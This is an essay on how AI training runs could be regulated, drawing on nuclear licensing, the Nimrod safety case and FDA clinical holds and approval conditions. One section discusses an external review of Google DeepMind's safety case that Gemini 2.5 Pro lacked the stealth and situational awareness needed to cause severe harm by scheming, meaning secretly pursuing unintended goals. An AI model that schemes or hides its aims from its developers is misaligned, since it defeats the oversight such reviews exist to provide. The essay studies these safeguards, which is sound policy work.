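The most important difference was probably what happened while a safety problem was unresolved. At Vogtle, an unresolved item kept fuel out of the reactor, so Southern Nuclear lost time until it had repaired the cables. The Nimrods kept flying during the four years it took to write their safety case, so an open hazard delayed nothing, and BAE and the ministry could save time and money by declaring the safety case finished.

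Vogtle's criteria were also harder to loosen. The license fixed them in advance, so Southern Nuclear could not decide that a half-inch gap was acceptable. The Nimrod team could make that kind of decision, and it reclassified the hazard that later destroyed XV230. At Vogtle, the final judgment belonged to an agency that sent its own inspectors to look at the cables. The Nimrod's customer made that judgment while under orders to cut costs, on the advice of a company that had not read the reports.

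However, Vogtle's criteria would not have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, because the fault was in the aircraft's design. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 failed. The crew operated the aircraft correctly, and it matched its design, so an inspector checking it against that design would have passed it. Vogtle's criteria showed only that Southern Nuclear had built the plant its license described. The NRC had reviewed the safety of that plant's design separately.

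A checklist is easy to enforce, but it covers only the failures its writers foresaw. A safety case can cover more, provided somebody competent is able to reject it. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, object to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to adapt to the system. Their objection is reasonable, especially for AI, where no one has an established safe design to copy. But the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had plenty of flexibility, and they used it badly because nobody stopped them.

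### What a developer would have to argue before training

Belfield proposes phasing in requirements as models become more capable, starting with notice of a run, then a risk assessment, and finally approval. The risk assessment could be a safety case covering the abilities and risks the developer expects, its information security, and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or auditors could carry out the assessment. At the last step, regulators would approve a run only if satisfied that the risks were low enough, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biology experiments.

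Only an approval requirement would by default keep a developer from starting, which is what mattered at Vogtle. The earlier steps would let it train as planned. Belfield expects little extra burden, because companies already assess risks when planning a run. That seems right for sharing an existing assessment, but not for approval, since a refusal could stop the whole run. The review itself need not delay training, because a developer could apply while still settling the design through small experiments.

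*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that a developer can make in a safety case. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause a given harm, a control argument is that it could but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but will not. Before training, there is no model to examine for trustworthiness, so the developer has to rely on a forecast that the model will lack the dangerous ability, on safeguards in case the forecast is wrong, or on both.

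A small calculation illustrates how the two combine. Let a be the probability that a run produces a dangerous ability, s the probability that the safeguards then fail, and r the highest risk that the regulator will accept. The developer must show that

a × s < r.

Suppose r is 1 in 1,000. If a forecast puts a at 1 in 10, the safeguards must fail less than 1 time in 100. A regulator who gives the forecast no weight would set a to 1, and the safeguards would then have to fail less than 1 time in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and no one can yet measure s this precisely. But a developer with a poor forecast could still make its case if its safeguards were good enough.

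The safeguards would have to work during training. Filters that stop customers from misusing a model don't protect against a thief who copies an unfinished checkpoint, or against employees who use the model internally before release. But a regulator can test the cluster's security before the model exists, much as NRC inspectors could examine cables before there was any fuel.

The developer could also change the run itself. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases should influence design from the start, for example by leading a developer to alter its pre-training methods so that the model learns less about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not only because they passed a test at the end. Removing dangerous material from the training data to win approval would be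 the equivalent of Vogtle's rewiring.

### The weaknesses of a safety case for a finished model

A safety case is hard to write even when the model exists. Google DeepMind published one that aimed to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders, who each worked about one day a week for three months.

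The safety case rests on two claims. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, and Google DeepMind offered test results as evidence. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm even if it was misaligned.

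The reviewers disputed the first claim with examples of great damage that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, since Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They had to set a threshold because Google DeepMind's safety case did not define the term. Still, one good counterexample shows that stealth is not always necessary, and no score on a stealth test can fix that part of the argument.

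They also found that the safety case did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also needed to explain when it would expire, because it relied on the model lacking several abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. That objection is even more serious for training, since the purpose of a run is to make the model more capable.

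Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument and its tests, which the reviewers praised as unusually explicit. But the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or written it only as research. If no decision depended on it, nobody had to resolve their objections. Feakins and colleagues see a wider risk of "paper safety" in AI, because most of the published work uses safety cases to justify deployment after a model is complete. They also discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod supports his concern about reasoning. But evidence can go unread too, as BAE's reports did, and the outside reviewers found the flaw in Google DeepMind's argument partly because the company had set it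 out step by step.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist

The main objection to requiring a safety case before training is that the model does not exist yet. The developer can only predict that it will be unable to design a virus, whereas an engineer can measure the gap between two cables. Research on such predictions has had mixed results.

Developers can forecast a model's overall error on its training task quite well from its size and the amount of data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual abilities are harder to forecast because some appear abruptly instead of following the smooth trend. A dangerous ability could appear unexpectedly even if the model's average error matched the forecast almost perfectly.

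The usual reply is to train smaller models first and extrapolate. The survey describes research in which developers used smaller models and partly trained copies of a large model to predict whether the large one would memorize a particular passage. In that setting, wrongly predicting that the passage is safe is much worse than a false alarm, because the developer ends up with a full-size model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A regulator could likewise design its tests to accept many false alarms in exchange for few misses. Cancelling a $500 million run over a false alarm would be expensive, though, so it makes more sense for an alarm to trigger extra testing.

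Forecasts from small models can also be falsely reassuring, because an ability that appears only above a certain size will be missing from every small model. The survey reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages when developers repeat a run, but some runs differ substantially. Developers rarely repeat the largest runs, so a regulator would usually have to judge from one attempt.

Google DeepMind already makes forecasts of this kind. Under its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a capability threshold. It sets its alarms below the threshold to leave a safety buffer and may test more often if progress speeds up. The assessment called for more detail on the forecasts behind that buffer, which a regulator would also need to set its own warning level.

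### Approval at checkpoints

Forecasts are easier over short stretches of training, so a regulator could approve a run only as far as the next checkpoint, test the model there, and then decide whether training may continue. Belfield envisages independent evaluations throughout training but does not set out such a scheme in detail. According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer and others also mention in their influential early framework for AI safety cases that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training.

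*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers a way to estimate how far apart the checkpoints could be. In 80 training runs, a warning signal appeared after about 84.3 percent of the time that the ability took to emerge. If training proceeds at a steady pace and the signal appears on day t, the ability should emerge on day t/0.843, roughly 0.19t days later. A signal on day 60 would give 11 days' notice, and one on day 10 would give less than 2.

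Suppose the regulator tests the model every ten days during a 100-day run. The signal gives more than ten days' notice only if it appears after about day 54. An earlier signal could appear just after one test, and the ability could emerge before the next. The most dangerous abilities would presumably come late in a run, when the notice is longest. Early in the run, it would be safer for the developer to monitor the signal continuously and pause as soon as it appeared.

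This arithmetic depends on a result that may not hold for frontier models. Doing 80 runs is affordable only with much cheaper models, and the method predicts when a known ability will emerge but not which unknown ones will. The forecasting rule has also been replaced once already. The first version predicted a fixed delay between signal and ability. Its intervals were right for 10 of 10 runs in one blind test and 9 of 10 in a second, but it failed when the researchers varied how they trained the models. The proportional version that replaced it was right for all five runs in a further blind test. A regulator who had adopted the first rule after its two successes would have needed to change it almost at once.

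Testing a checkpoint can also underestimate the model's abilities. A base model that has only been pre-trained may perform poorly on a task it could do well after reinforcement learning, or with more computing time to reason. Testers would need to give each checkpoint some of that later training before judging it, or set the threshold low enough to allow for the expected improvement.

Feakins and colleagues would object to dividing the safety case into stages. They criticize a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For instance, choices about pre-training data partly determine what reinforcement learning can bring out. This is a good reason to keep one safety case and revise it at each checkpoint, but it does not rule out making a decision at each checkpoint.

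The larger difficulty is cost. Nine two-day reviews would stretch a 100-day run to 118 days. At $5 million a day for hardware, the delays would cost $90 million if the chips sat idle. The actual cost would be lower because the company could run other experiments on the chips while it waited. But the company would still press the regulator to decide quickly or to let training continue during the review.

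That pressure would grow as the run went on. By day 90, the regulator would have approved the run eight times without incident, and the developer would have spent most of the money. Both would find it easy to believe that the model was safe anyway, as people had believed about the Nimrod. To resist this, the regulator could fix the criteria for the last checkpoint before the run began, as the NRC did at Vogtle, and keep training paused at each checkpoint until it had decided.

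## FDA clinical holds: stopping a drug while it is being developed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can issue a clinical hold, an order that forbids a company to test a drug on people or halts a test already under way. It can do this long before the drug is ready for approval. A clinical hold is the closest thing in American drug law to a power to stop a training run, but the default rule is looser than approval at checkpoints, because a drug trial may begin unless the FDA objects.

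### The 30-day rule

Part 312 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) sets out the procedure. A sponsor, often a drug company or a university researcher, sends the FDA its trial plan, animal studies and details of how it makes the drug. Nobody may receive the drug until the FDA clears the trial or 30 days pass without a hold.

Testing then normally goes through three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 no more than several hundred, and phase 3 up to several thousand. The FDA can impose a hold during any phase. The sponsor must then stop recruiting, and patients already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

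To hold a phase 1 trial, the FDA must find at least one of the following:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- the doctors running it are not qualified
- the brochure that briefs those doctors on the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring

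In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also hold a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated aims.

The FDA probably gets most of its power over trials from its authority to order a hold for missing information. It can stop a trial because the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to tell whether the drug is dangerous, without having to show that it is. The burden of proof therefore falls on the sponsor, even though the 30-day rule favors the sponsor.

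Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to resolve a problem before ordering a hold. The head of the review division can then impose one by telephone, and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has submitted a complete response, the FDA has another 30 days to lift the hold or maintain it. If the agency misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped, whereas before a hold, work can proceed if the FDA does not respond. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records that the agency answered 263 of 288 responses on time in fiscal year 2024, so sponsors waited past the deadline for answers to the other 25.

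### How often the FDA stops trials, and why

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9 percent) on hold within the first 30 days of review. It cited clinical problems in 67 cases, product quality in 60 and animal toxicology in 39, and some holds cited more than one. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the drug had not shown any sign of harming people. Usually the plan was missing something, such as a rule for when to stop giving the drug. Twenty-two applications lacked a proper certificate of analysis, which records what a batch of the drug contains, and seven omitted much or all of the manufacturing section.

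Sponsors could fix many of these apparent paperwork faults by sending in documents, but the trials could not start until the FDA judged the documents good enough. Sponsors got 64 of the 125 holds lifted within a year, after a median of 111 days. The remaining 61 amount to about 4 percent of all applications that year, and some of those sponsors may have given up.

The rate of holds was similar for cancer drugs. According to *Is FDA pressing pause on more cancer* (2024), the FDA put holds on 75 of the 956 products in applications submitted from 2014 to 2017. Two thirds of the 75 were put on hold before phase 1 began.

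Holds on newer kinds of treatment more often follow an injury. Among 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced between 2020 and 2022, the most common trigger was an adverse event or a death, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial protocol. By the end of the study, the FDA had lifted about 80 percent of these holds, after an average of 6.2 months. CGTLive (2024) describes a broader list of 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024. Of these, 48 arose from clinical data, 27 from manufacturing and 19 from preclinical data.

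Both lists are probably unrepresentative. The FDA keeps applications confidential, so the public learns of a hold only if the sponsor discloses it. A company is more likely to announce a death than a missing certificate. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that the drug center alone had 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, four times as many as the four-year list contains.

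That total was up from 198 in 2012, but much of the growth seems to come from more trials. *Is FDA pressing pause on more cancer* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found holds rose by 66 percent between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43 percent. Holds per application therefore rose by only about 16 percent.

At the FDA's biologics center, which handles gene therapies and vaccines, the share of applications placed on hold fell from 26 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4 percent by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An official credited earlier meetings with sponsors, better staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. If the official is right, many of the earlier holds concerned problems that a conversation could have solved, and the hold rate is a poor measure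 of how dangerous the drugs were.

### Rocket's heart treatment, from order to outcome

In late May 2025, the FDA put a clinical hold on Rocket Pharmaceuticals' phase 2 trial of RP-A501, a gene therapy for Danon disease, an inherited heart condition. A patient had developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid seeps out of the blood vessels and blood pressure drops. BioSpace's *Rocket Re-Ignites Phase II Trial After FDA Lifts Clinical Hold* attributes the hold to the patient's death, but Fierce Biotech's *Rocket launches from FDA hold* reports that the patient died of an infection after the hold began.

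Rocket had recently changed the treatment. To prevent a dangerous clotting disorder, it had added an immune drug called a C3 inhibitor to the preparation patients received beforehand, and it now named that drug as a possible cause of the leak. The FDA lifted the hold in under three months, on these terms:

| | Earlier treatment | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, in genome copies per kilogram of body weight | 67 trillion | 38 trillion |
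| C3 inhibitor | Included | Dropped |
| Next patients | | Three, one at a time, at least four weeks apart |

Rocket Pharmaceuticals said the new dose was 43 percent lower but still in the range that had shown signs of working. The gap between patients let doctors see how one person reacted before they treated another. One reason for a hold listed in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* is giving everyone a drug with unpredictable acute effects at the same time.

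The order delayed the trial for much longer than it was formally in force. That autumn, Rocket Pharmaceuticals did not expect to resume until the first half of 2026. By August 10, 2026, all three patients had completed their safety observation period without the leak, the clotting disorder or any other significant safety concern, according to Rocket Pharmaceuticals (2026). The trial's design called for 12 patients, but more than 14 months after the hold, the company had permission to treat only three and was still negotiating with the FDA over how to treat the rest.

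This condition was binding because the FDA changed the dose, the accompanying drugs and the schedule of a product that Rocket was still developing. Three patients are too few to prove that the new treatment is safe, but the restart exposed very few people while the company tested its safety.

### Partial holds and other ways to resume

A full hold stops all the work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one protocol or the recruitment of new patients. Of the FDA drug center's 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, 121 were partial.

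In a trial of the cancer drug emavusertib, the FDA barred new patients but let those who were benefiting continue at no more than 300 milligrams twice a day, according to OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib*. The agency also asked for more data on the drug's toxicity and on how the company had chosen its dose. MacroGenics had already paused recruitment for its trial of another cancer drug, lorigerlimab, after serious safety events that included a death. The FDA then imposed a partial hold, which meant the company could no longer restart recruitment on its own. Patients already in the trial could stay on the drug, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*.

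Drug sponsors can set their own criteria for pausing a trial. Intellia included such criteria in its protocols for two phase 3 trials of a gene-editing treatment, and a patient hospitalized with signs of severe liver damage met them in October 2025. The FDA put both trials on hold. The company estimated that about 450 people had already received the treatment (AABB, *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization*, 2025). Doctors could monitor these people but could not reverse the edit.

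The FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial first. Intellia had added liver tests and raised the trial's enrollment target from 50 patients to 60, according to Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials*. The hold on the larger trial, whose patients were generally older and at higher risk, lasted until about the start of March 2026, when Global Genes' *FDA Lifts Hold on Intellia’s Experimental Gene-Editing Therapy for ATTR-CM* (2026) reported that the FDA had lifted it.

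The FDA can impose a new hold on a program after lifting an earlier one. Alvarado (2026) reported in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* that the agency halted Regenxbio's Hunter syndrome program in August 2026, for the second time that year, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients. Regenxbio had sued the FDA in 2019 over holds on a different drug, complaining that the agency gave it no warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted those holds about two months later, though it is unclear whether the lawsuit was the reason.

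### Where the comparison with training breaks down

A company has little to gain from defying a clinical hold. It cannot sell the drug without approval, it needs trial data to win approval, and it has almost no use for an unapproved drug. A frontier model, by contrast, may repay its cost through internal use alone, so an AI regulator would need injunctions or criminal penalties to get the compliance that the FDA gets largely by controlling market access.

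Drug trials also produce different evidence from AI training runs. A trial exposes small groups of identifiable people to the drug, doctors examine them, and the sponsor must tell the FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days. One sick patient was enough to stop Rocket's trial. A training run may expose nobody until people use the model, so the developer would usually have no injuries to report, only test scores that somebody has to interpret. A regulator could seldom show an "unreasonable and significant risk" from those scores, so it would have to rely on the ground that the developer had not provided enough information. That ground suits AI fairly well, because missing information is most of the problem.

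Internal use resembles a clinical trial more than pre-training does. A developer could give a new model to 20 employees on an isolated network, then to several hundred, then to the whole company, and report what went wrong at each step. The regulator could halt the expansion without predicting from a half-trained checkpoint what the finished model would do. Staged expansion would not address theft of the weights, and a model that can attack computer networks mostly endangers people outside the company.

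Intellia's pausing criteria would carry over to training more easily. A developer could state in its application which test results would make it pause, and the regulator could object to the list within the 30 days. During the run, they would only have to agree on whether the model had produced one of those results.

Partial holds are attractive for AI because a regulator might use them when a complete stop seemed excessive. It could forbid further reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, cap the remaining compute, or limit access to the model to a few staff, while other work continued. Rocket could cut its dose by 43 percent and know that each patient would receive 43 percent less, but the effects of restricting AI training are harder to predict because abilities overlap. A model might still get better at hacking if its developer removed the hacking tasks but kept training it on ordinary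 programming.

A delay would also matter more for a training run than for a drug. The median wait in the 2013 figures was 111 days, which is short compared with the years it takes to develop a drug but longer than a 100-day training run. At $5 million a day, leaving chips idle for 111 days would cost $555 million, more than the run itself, so companies would probably fight a hold hard.

### What a 30-day default demands of the regulator

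A trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond to the application within 30 days, so the agency has to read every application in that time. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 new applications at the drug center in 2025, so about 160 were within their 30-day window on an average day. Over the same year, the center's staff fell from 6,058 to 5,044, according to RAPS's *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop*.

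Overwork may lead the agency to hold safe trials as well as let dangerous ones through, since a hold is an easy way to get more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold even after several rounds of questions. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics center, said that workload was one factor in the number of holds there. Scheineson represents the industry's side, but Marks had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

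An AI regulator would see far fewer applications than the FDA, but each would be harder to judge because the regulator would have no equivalent of the FDA's decades of experience with toxicology or its standard tests of batch purity. If it could not assess a training plan in 30 days, it would have to either let the run begin unexamined or stop it for lack of information, and stopping it would invite lawsuits like Regenxbio's.

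The drug rules are stricter for trials that will enroll people who cannot give informed consent, typically in an emergency. The sponsor of such a trial must have written authorization from the FDA before starting. The agency is still supposed to decide within 30 days, but its silence does not count as permission. People whom a frontier model might harm have not consented to its training either, so this exception is arguably a better precedent for the most dangerous training runs than the ordinary 30-day rule.

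## FDA conditions of approval: what companies had to do once a drug was on sale

A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA must take action to stop the sales. To keep some control, the agency attaches conditions to many approvals. Some limit who can get the drug, and others call for a study whose results may be years away.

### Limits on sales and duties to do research

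Under section 505(o)(3) of the federal drug law, the FDA can order a company to study a serious safety risk after approval. The agency calls these studies postmarketing requirements, as well as studies it requires under other laws, such as trials in children. All postmarketing requirements have deadlines. A postmarketing commitment is a study the company has agreed to do voluntarily (*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*). Many commitments are routine. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* counted 331 of them in the approval letters for 61 products from 2009 to 2012, and only 33 called for a new clinical trial. Most of the commitments were in a category that includes tests of manufacturing and product quality.

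A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy can limit who may prescribe or dispense a drug. If only specially trained doctors may prescribe it, the company loses all sales through other doctors from the first day. The FDA can also lift these limits, and its *2025 Safety and Availability Communications* (2025) records that it did so in June 2025 for CAR T-cell therapies, which treat cancer with a patient's own modified immune cells.

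The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for serious diseases, and companies that use it generally have to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug's benefit is real. Companies normally have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, or that it improves a measure already proven to predict this. Under accelerated approval, they can rely on a measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit, such as a shrinking tumor.

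| Condition | What the company must do | Sales in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Postmarketing requirement | Finish a study by a deadline | Continue |
| Postmarketing commitment | Finish a study it agreed to | Continue |
| Confirmatory trial | Test whether the drug really helps patients | Continue unless the FDA withdraws approval |
| Label change | Add warnings or narrow the approved use | Continue, and doctors may still prescribe it for other uses |
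| Restricted distribution | Supply only through permitted doctors or pharmacies | Continue within those limits |
| License suspension | Stop shipping | Stop |

A confirmatory trial can involve thousands of patients, but the company can still sell the drug as planned, at least until someone acts on the result.

### Late studies and rare penalties

By June 2022, the FDA's drug center had granted 282 accelerated approvals, according to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). Trials had confirmed the benefit of 140 products, and another 34 were off the market. Of the 108 still awaiting confirmation, 35 had held their approval for about three years or more.

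Companies often deliver the required research late. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared conditional approvals in the United States and Europe. Companies had delivered late, or were running late, on 40 percent of their obligations to the FDA and 61 percent of those to the European regulator. The American sample included only three unfinished studies, so the FDA figure is fairly uncertain.

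Companies have done worse with required studies in children. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* found that nearly half of these studies fell behind schedule while companies were conducting them. The FDA sent noncompliance letters about a few, and most of those were still late years afterward. The law lets the agency fine companies for late studies in adults but not in children. Companies can also ask for more time, and the FDA grants about 70 percent of these requests, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*.

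The power to fine has made little difference even where the FDA has it. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* says regulators in the United States and Europe rarely use their enforcement tools, and concludes that companies seem to have little to lose after a product is approved.

Regulators can also cause delays. In May 2022, 25 drugs in Canada had gone at least four years without meeting the conditions of their authorization, according to *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy*. About a quarter of Canadian drugs with open conditions had trials listed as complete, so the regulator may already have had some of the results.

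### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women at 19 American university centers between 1999 and 2002. Of those who received the drug, 37 percent gave birth before 37 weeks, the usual cutoff for preterm birth, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo.

FDA reviewers had doubts from the beginning. The placebo group's rate of preterm birth was unusually high compared with the roughly 37 percent that researchers later assumed for similar women, and more than a quarter of the participants came from a single center. The trial was also not designed to show that the babies were healthier. In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that fewer births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for that evidence. The FDA changed its position after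 new research showed that babies born at 34 to 36 weeks also had more health problems than babies born at term. It granted accelerated approval in February 2011, on condition that the company complete a second trial.

That trial had been under way since 2009. After approval, the company found it harder to recruit American women, who could now get Makena from a doctor without risking a placebo. In the end, 61 percent of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine, and the trial took until 2018. It showed no benefit from Makena. Among women given the drug, 23 percent gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 22 percent of those given the placebo. The share of babies who died or had one of several serious complications was 5.4 percent with the drug and 5.2 percent with the placebo.

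The FDA's drug center said it would not have approved Makena by any route if it had seen both trials at the start. But the drug stayed on the market for years after both sets of results were available. In October 2019, all 16 voting advisers agreed that the second trial had failed to confirm a benefit, and the drug center did not propose withdrawal until a year later.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report* (Witten, 2023), by the FDA official who presided over the hearing, gives the dates. The company asked for a hearing nine days after the proposal of October 5, 2020. The FDA took ten months to grant it. Preparations, including disputes over documents and the questions for the advisers, took another 14 months. The hearing lasted three days in October 2022. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market while the company ran another trial.

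Covis Pharma, the fifth company to own the drug, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It wanted to keep selling Makena to a higher-risk group, citing in part an analysis of 87 of the trial's participants. The FDA found no group of women who clearly benefited in both trials. Covis also warned that withdrawal would leave patients without an approved treatment and would hurt Black women in particular, because they have higher rates of preterm birth. It said some patients might turn to versions mixed by pharmacies, which do not meet the same manufacturing standards.

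Approval had created some of the dependence that Covis described. Makena was the standard treatment, and the FDA thought this was largely because it was the only approved drug. Its availability also made it harder to collect better evidence. The FDA estimated that another trial would take about ten years and doubted that American women would join one while they could get a prescription. The patients' representative on the committee agreed, saying that if Makena was on the market, "I would find a way to get it." One adviser expected instead that patients would avoid a trial of a drug the FDA had rejected.

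After the vote, Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily but wanted 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused the delay, Craven (2023) reports in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The agency withdrew approval with immediate effect in April 2023, two and a half years after proposing to do so and about 12 years after approving the drug.

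Makena is an unusually bad case. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before forced a company to remove a drug with accelerated approval, because earlier companies withdrew their drugs themselves once they knew the FDA would otherwise force them to. In the nearest precedent, the FDA withdrew Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections. The threat of withdrawal therefore usually works, but a company willing to fight can delay withdrawal for a long time.

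### Making companies start the trial first

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterward. According to MedCity News, the reform also lets the agency take enforcement action against companies that fall behind schedule. It revised the withdrawal procedure too, but exempted cases already in progress, including Makena's. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, the FDA considers a trial "under way" only if, among other things, it has begun enrolling patients and is far enough along to give confidence that it will finish on time.

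A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a drug would earn R a month, and the chance that its trial fails and ends sales is f. Once the drug is on the market, delaying the trial's result by a month is worth about

f × R

to the company, because it gains an extra month of sales if the result is bad. If the FDA won't approve the drug until the trial is under way, a month's delay in starting the trial costs the company about R. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that 31 of 133 settled cancer approvals, or 23 percent, ended in withdrawal. If we use that for f and assume that the drug earns $10 million a month, a month's delay gains the company $2.3 million after approval but costs it $10 million before.

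This leaves out the advantages of full approval, which give a company with a good drug a reason to hurry. Research on cancer drugs fits that pattern. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 approvals that companies had converted to full approval by August 2024. The median time to conversion was 2.2 years for drugs that extended patients' lives and 3.7 years for the others. Strong drugs may also produce clear results sooner, so companies' motives may not explain the whole difference.

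They also found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was running at approval and 5.6 years when it was not. The FDA's cancer data show a smaller gap, 3 years versus 4.9, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Companies that start early may be better organized in other ways, so forcing the rest to start early might save less time than these figures suggest.

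The evidence that the reform changed behavior is weak. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete. But so did 81 of the 102 cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, nearly all of them from before the reform. If that earlier rate had not changed, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of seeing 10 or more out of 11.

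Refusals are more persuasive evidence. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer center, said nobody should be surprised that the agency had begun rejecting applications whose trials were not far enough along. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes one rejection in which the company's trial was still testing doses and had not enrolled anyone in the part meant to confirm the benefit. Accelerated approvals continued under the stricter rule. Nature's *Accelerated Approvals* counts 6 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

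The reform might not have prevented the Makena problem. Makena's trial began two years before approval, but the company took nine years to finish it and then fought the result.

### Ixchiq: a license suspended in one day

The one exception among the 11 new drugs of 2023 was a vaccine for a tropical disease, evidently Ixchiq, which targets the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. The FDA approved it that November because it produced antibodies, though no trial had yet shown that it prevented illness.

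In April 2025, American health officials presented reports of serious illness after vaccination with a Valneva vaccine. In May they recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over. On August 6 the FDA ended the pause and approved new warnings on the label, but nine days later it found four more reports of serious illness. On August 21 it asked Valneva whether it would voluntarily stop distribution, and Valneva did not indicate that it would. The FDA suspended the license by telephone the next day. In its letter confirming the call, the FDA (2025) warned that further shipments could bring criminal penalties.

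The FDA could act this quickly because it can suspend a vaccine license, which stops sales at once, with only reasonable grounds to believe that the product is unsafe and a danger to health. To suspend approval of an ordinary drug like Makena, it must find an "imminent hazard" to public health, as Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) explains. Makena had risks, such as blood clots, but the main objection was that it did not appear to work. The FDA used the slower withdrawal procedure, during which a company may keep selling the drug.

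Ixchiq also had fewer people depending on it. About 23,000 Americans had received it, and Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported first-half 2025 sales of $10.2 million, out of $123 million for the whole company. Officials' attitudes may also have mattered, since Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Vaccine Suspensions* describes the decision as part of a wider shift in American vaccine policy.

It is less certain that the FDA was right. Prasad, the official who suspended the license, gave the reasons in a memo, *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*. It lists 32 serious cases worldwide, including three deaths, one of them almost certainly due to the vaccine. It also cites an assessment of travelers spending six months in an area with a severe outbreak, which estimated that the vaccine would prevent 220 hospitalizations and cause 250 serious adverse events per 100,000 people aged 65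 and over. But the memo also counts 25 actual reports among 18,445 older recipients, or 136 per 100,000. At that rate, the vaccine would prevent more hospitalizations than it caused serious adverse events.

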